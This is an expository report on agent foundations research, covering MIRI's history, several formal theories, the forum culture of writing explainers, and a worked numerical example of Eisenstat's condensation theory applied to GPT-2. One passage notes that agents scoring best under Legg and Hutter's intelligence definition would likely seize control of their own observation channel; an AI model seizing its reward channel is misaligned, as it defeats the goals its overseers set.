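# How worked examples and expository writing make abstract agent foundations research usable

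## What is agent foundations, and what does it mean to be able to use it?

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, beliefs, goals and decisions are. An agent here is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person is an agent, a chess program is a narrow one, and a future AI system might be far more capable than either. Researchers do this work to help solve AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people intend. They suspect that nobody could justifiably be confident in a solution until the words in the problem have exact meanings.

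*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the field's founding document, illustrates the kind of question involved with a deterministic program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In that game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed while varying the program's own, so it recommends defection, even though the two moves cannot differ. A better recommendation requires an account of what would happen if the program made a move that it will not in fact make, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory account. It was also unclear whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, or whether an opponent that matches the program 98% of the time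 does.

### Where the name came from, and who does the work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, released that document in December 2014 under the title *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. According to a July 2016 note added to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI changed the title because it was about to start a second agenda, on machine learning systems, and wanted to distinguish the two. The older agenda covered how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it could trust a successor smarter than itself. It also covered agents that accept correction and agents that learn human values.

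MIRI, which named the field, has since stopped working in it. MIRI says agent foundations was its main research from 2013, more engineering-heavy work took over between 2017 and 2020, and policy and public communication came after that. MIRI (2024) said it made the change because technical work had gone too slowly and only an international halt to frontier AI research was likely to avert catastrophe. Its newsletter reported that the agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. Abram Demski (2024) wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month.

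The work of 2026 therefore comes from individuals and small groups. Much of the field publishes on the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Foundations* index lists posts in which Vanessa Kosoy announced three papers on sequence prediction between April and September 2026 and Sam Eisenstat set out research directions in July. Cole Wyeth posted several times on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable environment, and an organisation called AIXI Labs announced itself in July. Alex Altair runs a fellowship through the research group Dovetail. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Iliad, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series, with about 35 places.

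The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that *Natural abstractions*, the neighbouring study of how minds form concepts, occupied between one and ten full-time people. Such head counts are rough, and each entry in the review took about two hours to compile, but the order of magnitude shows that a new idea in this field starts with very few people who could take it up.

### Why the typical product is a definition

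Soares and Fallenstein explained their method using chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching a tree of moves and replies and backtracking from the results. The full tree is far too large to build, so Shannon's description was not yet a usable program. But it defined exactly what a chess program approximates, and without it there would be little reason to trust any particular shortcut. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

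This is why people in the field mostly produce definitions and theorems about them. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, Altair (2025) described spending days reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove things, and had trouble seeing how an experiment would help. Altair wrote that the agents in question do not exist yet and that current models do not show the phenomenon being studied. The nearest precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without building anything.

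One commenter on the post argued that experiments connect a mathematical framework to the world, and that people remember the few elegant theories that found a use and forget the many that did not. The commenter added that a theory of agency can already be tested on humans and current AI models, and that computation may have been unusually easy to formalize. A second commenter listed ideas that began in thought alone, including Turing machines, information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, and said that most experiments are forgotten too. The first commenter agreed that thinking comes first but insisted that every one of those ideas was later tested against evidence. That seems right, and it leaves most definitions in agent foundations in an awkward position, because they have not yet been tested.

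In the meantime, someone has to judge these definitions, which is harder than judging a measurement. Another laboratory can check a measurement by repeating it, but that doesn't work for a definition, which can be consistent and still capture something other than what its author meant. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence, roughly, as the ability to earn reward across all computable environments, where the reward reaches the agent through its observations. Soares and Fallenstein objected that the top scorers would probably include agents that seize control of their own observation channel. Finding this problem required working out which agents would score well, because no instrument could have revealed it.

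Often researchers do not even agree on what success would look like. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) called this a major obstacle in their own subject, assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. They wrote that the usual tactic is to list properties a good reasoner should have and check proposals against the list. Even a requirement as basic as computability rules out a 2013 proposal by Hutter and others, which no computer program can approximate. A reader who cannot apply a definition to a case or derive a consequence from it has no way to test it.

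### Four theories

Logical induction is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty, because if some distant digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true. They require that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can earn unlimited profit. Prices that meet this condition settle near 10% for "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" when *n* is large, provided the digits are hard to predict. The researchers called their algorithm for computing such prices "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

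Infra-Bayesianism concerns a different gap in standard probability, which appears when realizability fails. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses an agent considers. Suppose an agent watches a coin and considers only two hypotheses, which it thinks equally likely: that the coin lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time, with each toss independent of the rest. The coin actually alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. After the first heads, the agent leans towards the 70% hypothesis and gives heads a 58% chance on the next toss, although tails is certain. The tails then brings it back to even odds, and after a thousand tosses it is still there. If it had given the alternating pattern a 1% chance at the start, that hypothesis would have overtaken the other two combined by the sixth toss and reached 96% by the tenth. Leaving a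 hypothesis out amounts to giving it probability zero, and updating by Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability of zero.

One repair is to consider every computable environment, as a predictor proposed by Ray Solomonoff in 1964 does. That predictor is outside the world it predicts, but a real agent is a small part of its world and cannot hold a complete description of it, so realizability generally fails for real agents. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to explain how such an agent can still learn and act well. A hypothesis in their theory may be partial. For example, it may specify that every second coin toss lands tails and leave the other tosses unspecified. Mathematically, a hypothesis is a generalized set of probability distributions rather than a single distribution, and the agent chooses whatever does best in the worst case that the set allows. Many readers have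 found the theory difficult.

Finite factored sets are a tool for working out what came before what. The methods of the computer scientist Judea Pearl can often recover causal order from statistics, but only after someone has chosen the variables, and a doctor who misidentifies a symptom starts with the wrong ones. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts with a set of possible situations and no given variables, and considers every way of splitting the set into independent questions, or factors, whose answers together single out one situation. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four such splittings, one of which pairs "is it below 2?" with "is it even?". One variable comes before another if the factors it depends on are only some of the factors the other depends on.

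Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about what a concept is and when two minds would arrive at the same concepts. It uses latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that people posit to organize observed ones, as the unknown bias of a coin organizes a run of tosses. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the theory's scoring by analogy to a library of notebooks, where a good arrangement lets a clerk answer whatever questions a visitor brings by fetching little text. Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close enough to the ideal posit approximately matching latent variables.

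### Four grades of use

Someone who has read the last few paragraphs can say roughly what each theory is for, but cannot yet do anything with any of them. To track such differences, this report grades uptake, meaning the use of an idea by people other than its authors, on a scale of four grades: stating the idea, computing with it, applying it, and extending or refuting it. The scale was made for this report, and researchers in the field do not use it. Entropy, Shannon's measure of average information, is a convenient example because so many people have reached every grade with it.

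Stating the idea means being able to write down the formula and say what its parts are. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

Computing means calculating a concept's numerical value in a case someone else has set up. For example, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because most of its tosses are unsurprising.

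Applying is bringing the idea to a problem of one's own, which nobody has put into the right form. Demski's example is Alice, who keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder and wants short entries. Suppose half her visitors are starlings, a quarter sparrows, an eighth robins and an eighth jays. The entropy is 1.75 bits, and if she writes 0 for a starling, 10 for a sparrow, 110 for a robin and 111 for a jay, her entries average exactly 1.75 digits, which no code can beat. The arithmetic is the easy part. Alice also had to decide which events to record, where her probabilities come from, and whether brevity is really what she wants, and the formula is silent on all of that. (Someone who calls a chaotic meeting "high-entropy" has not applied the idea in this sense, or even stated it.)

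Extending an idea means changing it, and refuting it means finding where it fails. If Alice later wants to look up one particular visit, an optimally compressed diary is bad for that because she typically has to decompress it before she can read anything. Condensation extends information theory by keeping Shannon's entropies but scoring the effort of answering questions instead of the length of the whole record. In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski refuted the proposal by Hutter and others mentioned above by proving that no computable procedure approximates it.

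### Explainers, popularizations and distillations

An explainer is a text, talk or video meant to make an existing idea understandable. Original research puts forward a new definition, method or result. A popularization is for a wider audience than an explainer and aims only to show what the idea is about and why anyone cares, so it can leave out how the idea works. On the scale above, a popularization rarely gets readers past stating an idea in words, but a good explainer ought to get some of them as far as computing.

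In practice, one text can popularize a theory, explain it and go beyond the original paper. Demski wrote *Condensation* "to popularize" Eisenstat's theory and sent readers to the original paper for the mathematics. Yet much of the post is careful explanation, with a table that matches each part of the notebook story to a term in the theory. The post also goes beyond the paper in places, since the notebook story uses an algorithmic version of the theory, about particular strings of text, while the paper uses a probabilistic one.

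Writers on the forums often call an explainer a distillation, as in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle*, a series that LessWrong lists in its index. In machine learning, the word has an unrelated meaning, which is training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. A reader who searches for "distillation" and "AI" will mostly find the machine learning work, which is a good reason to say "explainer".

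## How do these ideas reach other researchers without journals?

Finite factored sets reached most of their readers through the forum LessWrong, where on 23 May 2021 Garrabrant posted the edited transcript of a talk about them. The transcript opened a sequence, a series of linked posts meant to be read in order. Later posts contained the definitions and proofs, which Garrabrant also collected into the paper on temporal inference. A podcast interview, AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), came out a month after the talk, and a newsletter summarised the theory for people who followed alignment research less closely.

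Other people then began explaining the theory. Kehrenberg (2022), in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples*, worked through small cases familiar from Pearl's causal graphs because there was "little secondary literature" on it. That December, Magdalena Wache published an illustrated explainer with exercises, half as long as the talk. On LessWrong's *Finite Factored Sets* page, the talk has 148 points from readers' votes and 95 comments, Wache's explainer has 174 points and 35 comments, and one of Garrabrant's technical posts, on conditional orthogonality, has 29 points and two comments. Votes don't measure understanding, but most people who discussed the theory seem to have read the talk or the illustrated explainer rather than the proofs.

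Some ideas spread further, into reading groups, problem sheets, courses and workshops. No journal editor has to approve them at any stage, and the people who set up these channels intended that.

### Why a forum and not a journal

Agent foundations had its own small forum from about 2015. According to the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, the AI Alignment Forum replaced it, opening as a trial in July 2018 and officially on 29 October 2018. The team behind LessWrong built the new site. They wrote in their launch announcement that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that the internet now allowed "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They thought a forum was a more promising way for a young field to develop its standards, and they wanted newcomers to be able to watch the experts talk and eventually join in.

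Between 50 and 100 researchers could post directly to the AI Alignment Forum. Everything they posted there also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment, and forum members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* That is four or five comments per post, but the count doesn't show how often anyone checked a proof. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that research that appears only on the forum or as a preprint may get no deep feedback at all. Some researchers instead got careful criticism in private shared documents, which later readers could not see.

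Before the launch, the team asked people invited to the trial how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, and 34 answered. On a scale where 3 meant once every month or two and 4 meant once every week or two, explanations and summaries of earlier research averaged 3.7, and new theoretical research averaged 4.4. So the experts wanted explainers too, although they presumably needed them least.

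### *Embedded Agency*

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), one of the sequences that launched the forum, is the researchers' own explanation of MIRI's research problems, in hand-drawn panels and a longer text. They added a lightly rewritten paper in early 2019 and substantially revised every version in August 2020.

*Embedded Agency* begins with Alexei, a character playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is in effect a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can also hold the whole game in his mind. Traditional theories of rational action treat every agent as if it were in Alexei's position, but a robot in the physical world is a small part of that world, like the agents that infra-Bayesianism is meant for. Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting difficulties into four areas.

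Little of the sequence was new research. In a comment on its first post, *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant called the sequence a "refactoring" of agent foundations. MIRI had previously presented the problems as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI. The sequence presented mostly the same problems as parts of one mystery, what it is to be an agent inside the world. Readers could be curious about that without first accepting MIRI's views on AI risk.

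Many readers were grateful for the sequence. One reviewer wrote that this was the first time they felt they understood MIRI's research, and another that the sequence's terms had become part of their basic toolkit. On the scale of uptake, these readers could state the problems. The sequence could not take them much further because it is, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe it, an informal survey of obstacles, which gives readers little to compute.

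At least one beginner found *Embedded Agency* a confusing introduction to alignment, particularly in the illustrated version. They started with it in late 2021 because the forum's introductory reading list put it first, and they described the problem in a comment under the AI Alignment Forum FAQ. They came to appreciate it later. The admiring reviewers may have reacted differently because some of them had already puzzled over MIRI's work, so the drawings helped them with a question the beginner did not yet have. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has since released a narrated version for its students.

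### Research debt

Writing like this takes time that a researcher could spend on new results. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) has become the standard account of why researchers do so little of it.

They start from a trade-off. An author can work hard on an explanation and spare the reader effort, or do the minimum and leave the reader to struggle. If explaining takes $a$ hours and each of $N$ readers then needs $b$ hours to understand, the total cost is

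$$a + bN .$$

An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it, so a little more effort on the explanation can save a lot of time overall. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours. Research debt builds up when authors skip this work. As it grows, researchers find it harder to understand one another and retreat into narrower specialties, which fragments the field.

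The debt takes four forms, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page quotes in full. Some important ideas have no good explanation. Some are still as rough as their discoverers left them. Others come with bad notation that stuck because it came first, as when physicists call an object with extra electrons negative. And there are too many papers, most of which are hard to summarise in a sentence.

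Olah and Carter thought that good explanations often transform an idea, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it. So they warned against leaving explanation to less skilled non-experts. They believed that many people wanted to explain ideas but had no career path, few places to learn, and colleagues who did not count explaining as research.

The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that aimed to solve this last problem by giving explanations the standing of academic publications. This didn't work as hoped. When Distill (2021) suspended publication, its editors wrote that open-minded institutions already took good unconventional articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that the others remained unconvinced. The number of articles was limited because they took a lot of work and required a rare combination of scientific and design skill. The editors,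 all volunteers, had spent more than 50 hours improving some early articles, and several burned out.

### Wentworth's call

*Distillation and research debt* brought the essay back to the attention of EA Forum readers in March 2022. A few weeks later John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on natural abstractions, made a similar case for alignment in *Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022). He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results intelligible, and used a recent post of his own as an example. The post defined an abstraction as information that many parts of a system carry redundantly, and argued that this is equivalent to an earlier definition, information relevant far away. He published it about two months after working out the rough mathematics because explaining it took so long. He still didn't think the explanation was very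 good, and he hadn't yet explained in writing why the result was interesting.

Olah and Carter's formula gives a rough idea of whether such a delay is worthwhile. Suppose the two months were full-time work, or about 340 hours. With 100,000 readers, the explanation makes up for that time if it saves each of them about twelve seconds. With 35 readers, the number of places at the Carnegie Mellon conference, it has to save each of them nearly ten hours. Explaining a theory as hard as infra-Bayesianism might well save that much, but explaining most forum posts would not, so a field this small has to be selective about what it explains.

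Wentworth proposed two kinds of job. An independent distiller would read other people's published work and explain its motivation, find new examples, and extract the intuitive story behind the argument. Wentworth's example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a somewhat wider audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller would work directly with one researcher or a small team and write regular accounts of what they were thinking. This would save the researchers time and let outsiders see the work sooner, and a good example might speed up the research itself. Mark Xu had done this for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, apparently as a route into technical research of his own. (The authors of infra-Bayesianism were advertising a similar position at about the same time.)

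Wentworth thought writing ability was scarce, but he put more weight on the ability to invent examples while reading a mathematical argument and to work out what the argument means intuitively. A distiller also has to do most of the work needed for the reader to understand the research, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to do much. He expected the hardest part of the adjunct job to be finding a researcher to work with. He suggested that independent distillers publish a few pieces and use them to apply for grants, for instance from the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed that November.

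### What the call produced

The first large response came within three weeks, when EA UC Berkeley's *Calling for Student Submissions* offered university students prizes of up to $2,500 for explaining a post, paper or research agenda in AI safety. The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities. First prize went to Adam Khoja of Berkeley for an explainer of Wentworth's own selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agent that evolution, markets or training tend to produce. Second prize went to Gabriel Wu of Harvard for an explainer on a topic in ordinary machine learning, adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that fool image classifiers.

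Two judges working in alignment scored each entry, mainly for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. The scoring did not test whether readers could do anything new afterwards. The organiser, who had spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest, found the entries helpful to read but justified the effort mostly by the talented students it had found. The contest did fairly well as recruitment. After consulting Wentworth, the organiser reported that the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors.

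*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) then invited applications for a six-week trial of a training course, starting in mid-September, with three to five groups of three or four people and a facilitator for each. Participants would spend one week on why explainers are useful and another on how to structure one. They would then learn to work through difficult material, write an explainer over two weeks, and review how it had gone. The organisers had rebuilt the course from scratch on Wentworth's advice, and admitted that they weren't sure what makes an explainer great. One applicant thought the opening was too theoretical and suggested that everyone write something short in the first week, get feedback and revise it. That would probably have been better, given how little anyone knew about the theory. Little is publicly known about what the participants wrote.

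The best-documented success came out of SERI MATS, where Wentworth led a workshop on writing explainers. One result was Wache's pictures of finite factored sets. Two years later Wache moved from explaining the theory to extending it, as one of three equal lead authors on a paper with Garrabrant. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts the theory to deal with a weakness of causal graphs, which go wrong when one variable is an exact function of others, as an average is of the measurements behind it. In the new framework, two variables are structurally independent if they depend on entirely separate factors. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent, and extends the result to cases where some information is already known.

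This is only one case, and Wache was already in a programme for aspiring researchers, so the explainer may not have been the cause. The case does fit the pattern Wentworth had seen in Xu. If people who explain research well tend to become researchers, a field can gain a researcher each time and still be short of people to explain its work.

### Objections

Several commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that explaining was a separate job. One pointed out that original researchers also read, get confused and gradually become less confused, but don't write down how. Someone preparing to teach an idea may also discover that it is wrong, which is original research. This commenter had spent most of the previous five months on explanatory writing and suspected that they had learned more from it than any reader would. Another argued that "distilling" makes sense where the basic unit of work is a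 theorem that may be badly written up but is hard to dispute, but that much of alignment is a running argument in which clarifying and objecting are the work. This second commenter saw no need for a special word when "writing", "teaching" and "explaining" were available.

A mathematician raised a different worry, about excusing researchers from explaining their work. The mathematician worked in two areas of geometry, one where authors have to explain themselves thoroughly and one where incomplete explanations are normal. People in the second area sometimes move faster, but they leave gaps in the foundations that cause a lot of trouble later, and they can miss a critical point because nobody wrote out the details. Within Wentworth's proposal, this objection seems to apply most to the independent distiller, who arrives after publication and may have no access to the details the author skipped.

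*The benefits of distillation in research* defends the practice with an argument that partly concedes the first objection. It argues that reorganising existing ideas gives researchers new ways of looking at a problem, so someone stuck on infra-Bayesianism might borrow a framing from another part of alignment. On this view, the explainer finds better questions and researchers answer them. But the post relies on invented examples, and its author admits little confidence in its estimate of how much faster research would go. The factored space paper is better evidence because its new framing came with a theorem.

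The sharpest disagreement was over who should write the explanations. One commenter thought that many people who would not become very effective alignment researchers might be more useful writing explainers. Olah and Carter had rejected this idea, and what happened over the next two years gave their view some support. A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* wrote that some of the resulting explainers were great but many were "kinda meh", and that they now flinched at the word "distillation" in a title. The reviewer thought it was reasonable for beginners to write explainers to help themselves understand something, but when many beginners publish them, readers have a harder time finding the good ones. The reviewer also noticed that Wentworth had called for distillers, people who would invest in an uncommon skill, while the community had mostly responded with contests and training exercises,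 which produce distillations.

That criticism is only one reader's impression, but it agrees with what Distill's editors had concluded a year before the contest. A prize of a few hundred dollars can pay for a student's weekend, but not for months spent learning a theory. The contest's judges also had no way to supply the 50 hours of editing that turned some of Distill's submissions into good articles.

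### Teaching in 2026

More recent efforts use exercises and teachers instead of the essays used in the 2022 programmes. The largest for the mathematical side of alignment is the Iliad Intensive, a month-long in-person course that Iliad first ran in London in April 2026, with 16 students from 40 applicants. Students attend five days a week and study a new subject each day, through about six and a half hours of lectures, reading, discussion, mathematical exercises and coding. The organisers' early impression was that students liked the exercises, the coding and the variety.

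Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel then released the lecture notes and the exercises with solutions in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*. About 20 people had helped to write them. Iliad reported that participants generally recommended the course, though the teaching was uneven and some questioned the choice of topics. The Dovetail fellowship put the materials on its reading list.

Forum commenters also reviewed the notes informally. The notes introduce agent foundations with the argument that an agent whose preferences run in a circle can be led through a series of trades that leave it worse off, so an agent that reliably avoids this must act as if it were maximising some quantity. A commenter who had published a criticism of that argument was surprised that the notes did not mention the dispute. A second commenter accepted the criticism but defended the conclusion for many practical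 tasks, where success can be ranked from worse to better. Students who read only the notes will miss this exchange.

For the rest of the year, Iliad scheduled a three-month mentored research fellowship and four more Intensives in Berkeley and London between August and November. The August Intensive immediately followed Iliad's annual conference. Iliad is also helping to start an Alignment Journal, which will favour foundational research.

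General introductions to AI safety are easier to find, but they rarely cover this material. The summer 2026 reading group in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by MIT students, met weekly for eight weeks to discuss AI trends, evidence of misalignment, technical safety methods and policy, with no work between meetings. Participants could learn about the field's concerns in that time, but would hardly have enough time to learn a proof.

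Even the Intensive spends little time on any one theory. Its day on agent foundations covers logical induction and five other topics, which leaves about an hour for each. Condensation shares a day with natural latents, Wentworth's related theory of concepts. Infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets do not appear in the Iliad module descriptions, so a student who wants to learn either still has to start from the forum posts.

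## What does a worked example add to an abstract definition?

Condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts, is a convenient case for comparing a definition with an example, because forum readers met the two months apart. Eisenstat's 2025 paper has about forty pages of mathematics, which specify what a good way of organising information is but give no procedure for finding one. Demski retold the theory as a story in November 2025. In April 2026 an explainer on LessWrong put numbers into it, and its author then applied the theory to a language model. (The paper has some examples of its own, but Demski thought the theory needed many more.)

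### The notebook story

In *Condensation*, Demski asks the reader to imagine managing an information desk. The manager knows every question that guests might ask, but the clerks can't memorise all the answers, so the manager writes them in notebooks and tags each notebook with one or more questions. A guest asks all their questions at once. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions and follows the instructions inside perfectly. The manager doesn't care how much thinking this takes, only how much text the clerk has to fetch.

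A notebook with several tags holds material that several answers share. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook had its own chapter on them, the clerk would carry that chapter twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids the duplication. This helps only because guests can ask several questions at once; otherwise, the clerk would never have to carry both copies.

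A reader can follow all this and still misjudge the theory. One commenter suspected that the best arrangement was one notebook per question, which would make condensation a poor account of concepts. Demski replied that this arrangement usually isn't the best, and that the right thing was to "work examples to get an intuition for what happens". Another comment asserted that one notebook per question is always "perfect". A reader can settle the matter from the story, but only by inventing some contents for the notebooks and counting.

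### The definition

In the paper, the questions become observed random variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and each notebook becomes a latent random variable $Y_B$, where $B$ is the set of observed variables that the latent contributes to. The April explainer calls $B$ the scope of the latent, and it corresponds to the notebook's tags. Most possible scopes can stay empty. The only firm requirement is that all the latents contributing to $X_i$ together determine $X_i$ exactly.

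A query is a set $A$ of observed variables. To answer it, one reads every latent whose scope overlaps $A$, and the simple score is the total entropy of what one reads:

$$s(A) = \sum_{B \cap A \neq \varnothing} H(Y_B).$$

The latents in this sum have to reveal the values of all the variables in $A$, so the score is at least the joint entropy $H(X_A)$, the information those variables contain together. The excess is the score minus this entropy, or the number of bits one reads unnecessarily.

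Eisenstat also defines a more lenient score, the conditioned score. Whenever a clerk fetches a notebook, the clerk also fetches every notebook that has all the same tags and more, so the narrower notebook can rely on the wider ones, as a book on fluid mechanics can assume the reader has the book on differential equations. The conditioned score counts only the entropy left in $Y_B$ for someone who already knows the latents with strictly larger scopes. An arrangement is a perfect condensation if its conditioned score equals $H(X_A)$ for every query.

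The main theorem concerns agreement between two people who each find a perfect condensation of the same observed variables. For any scope, the information that one person filed at that scope or wider is enough to compute what the other filed there. An approximate version covers imperfect arrangements. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a related guarantee for a single latent variable.

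A patient reader can now write down the score and state the theorem, but will still find it hard to tell from the formulas whether a low score is related to sensible concepts.

### Three words and seven queries

The April explainer uses a very small world. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen independently and with equal chances from the topic's two words, which are "cat" and "dog" for animals and "hammer" and "saw" for tools. One draw might be "cat, dog, cat" and another "saw, hammer, saw".

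Each word is one of four equally likely possibilities, so it has 2 bits of entropy. One of those bits is the topic, which all three words share, and the other is private to the word. Any two words together therefore contain 3 bits, and all three contain 4. The explainer compares three ways of filing this information:

- *Separate words*: each word goes in its own file, with nothing shared.
- *Shared topic*: the topic goes in a file for all three words, and each word's own file holds just its private bit.
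- *Misfiled topic*: the topic goes in a file for words 2 and 3 only. Word 1's file must then hold the whole word, because nobody could rebuild the word without the topic.

There are seven possible queries. These are the numbers of bits one has to read for each:

| Query | Minimum | Separate words | Shared topic | Misfiled topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Word 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
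| Word 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 24 | 19 | 22 |
| Excess | – | 5 | 0 | 3 |

For instance, answering a query about words 1 and 2 under the misfiled arrangement requires reading all of word 1 (2 bits), the topic (1 bit) and word 2's private bit (1 bit). That is 4 bits when 3 would be enough, because word 1's file already contains the topic.

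The "separate words" column, which represents one notebook per question, has the largest excess of the three, so the comment that this arrangement is always perfect is wrong. The arrangement is as good as any other for single words and fails only when someone asks about two or more words.

Once the table exists, other arrangements are easy to try. Ordinary compression would put all 4 bits in one file. That is ideal for the last query, but looking up a single word then requires reading all 4 bits, and the total excess is 9 bits. We could also file the topic for all three words and keep each word whole in its own file. The excess is then 12 bits under the simple score, the worst yet, but zero under the conditioned score, because someone who already has the topic learns only 1 new bit from each word. This shows in numbers what the allowance for wider notebooks does, and why the agreement theorem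 compares everything filed at a scope *or wider*. Two people might differ over whether to repeat the topic in the individual files, but anyone with the topic can translate between the two versions.

We can also change the data. Suppose the third word is unrelated to the topic and equally likely to be any of the four. The topic then belongs in a file for words 1 and 2, and the excess is again zero. If it stays in the file for all three, someone who asks about word 3 alone reads 1 irrelevant bit. The score is therefore worse when a scope is too narrow, which leads to duplication, or too wide.

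In the four grades of use, the worked example takes a reader from stating the theory to computing with it. The arithmetic is simple enough for a school exercise, but doing it requires deciding what the observed variables are, which latents exist and what counts as reading a latent. A reader can easily miss these decisions when reading the formula.

### From the table to GPT-2

The explainer's author next trained a tiny language model on the three-word data. A simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity recovered the topic every time. This gave the author a latent variable but not its scope, so the author needed a rule for deciding which words the topic was about.

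One standard way to study a feature inside a model is to delete it and see which predictions get worse. Deleting the topic here would worsen the predictions of words 2 and 3, but not of word 1, which the model has to predict before it has read anything. This reasonable method would therefore give the topic a scope of words 2 and 3, the same misfiled arrangement that had looked like an arbitrary mistake. The author instead gave each feature the scope of the words it was statistically correlated with, which put the topic in the right place.

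The author next compared methods for extracting features from larger models. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions in a model's internal activity, only a few of which are active for any one input. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. The author turned each feature into a yes/no variable by choosing a threshold, assigned it a scope, kept the most informative few, and measured how many bits those saved compared with storing every word separately.

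The first test used artificial data with known answers, made up of eight tokens (normally the units of text that a language model processes, but here short lists of numbers) and seven shared yes/no properties. One property concerned all eight tokens, two each concerned half of them, and four each concerned a neighbouring pair. Each property was "yes" 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between the score for separate storage and the ideal score. It scored best when the threshold made each feature active 15% of the time, although nobody had given the program that figure. Principal component analysis and the random directions did much worse.

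The author then used 50,000 openings of children's stories, each eight words long, with a small model and with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The methods ranked in the same order, by smaller margins. The autoencoder's top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a", so it gives information about every position in the opening. The top feature from principal component analysis responded to whether the last word was a function word such as "the" or "to".

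A third task reversed the result, and principal component analysis clearly performed better, which the author had not expected. In this task, GPT-2 read five random words and then the first one again, and had to continue with the second. The information shared between positions 1 and 6 is the identity of the first word, which is about 5.6 bits because the words came from a pool of 50.

The explanation can be checked by hand. Each method could use four yes/no features. The autoencoder's features were nearly all of the form "the first word is *gym*", which is true 2% of the time. Four such features carry only about 0.56 bits together, since all four are false 92% of the time. The other method's features each covered about a fifth of the pool, and four of those can carry up to 2.9 bits. When the author reduced the pool to eight words, the other method's lead shrank in proportion. The author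 also tried three kinds of data in which no method should have found anything shared, including sums that GPT-2 can't do, and every method came within about 0.1 bits of separate storage.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the code in a long session with the author. If anything, this makes the hand calculation more valuable, because someone who did not write the program line by line can at least check that it returns 0 for the shared topic and 5 for separate words.

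### Which choices belong to the theory?

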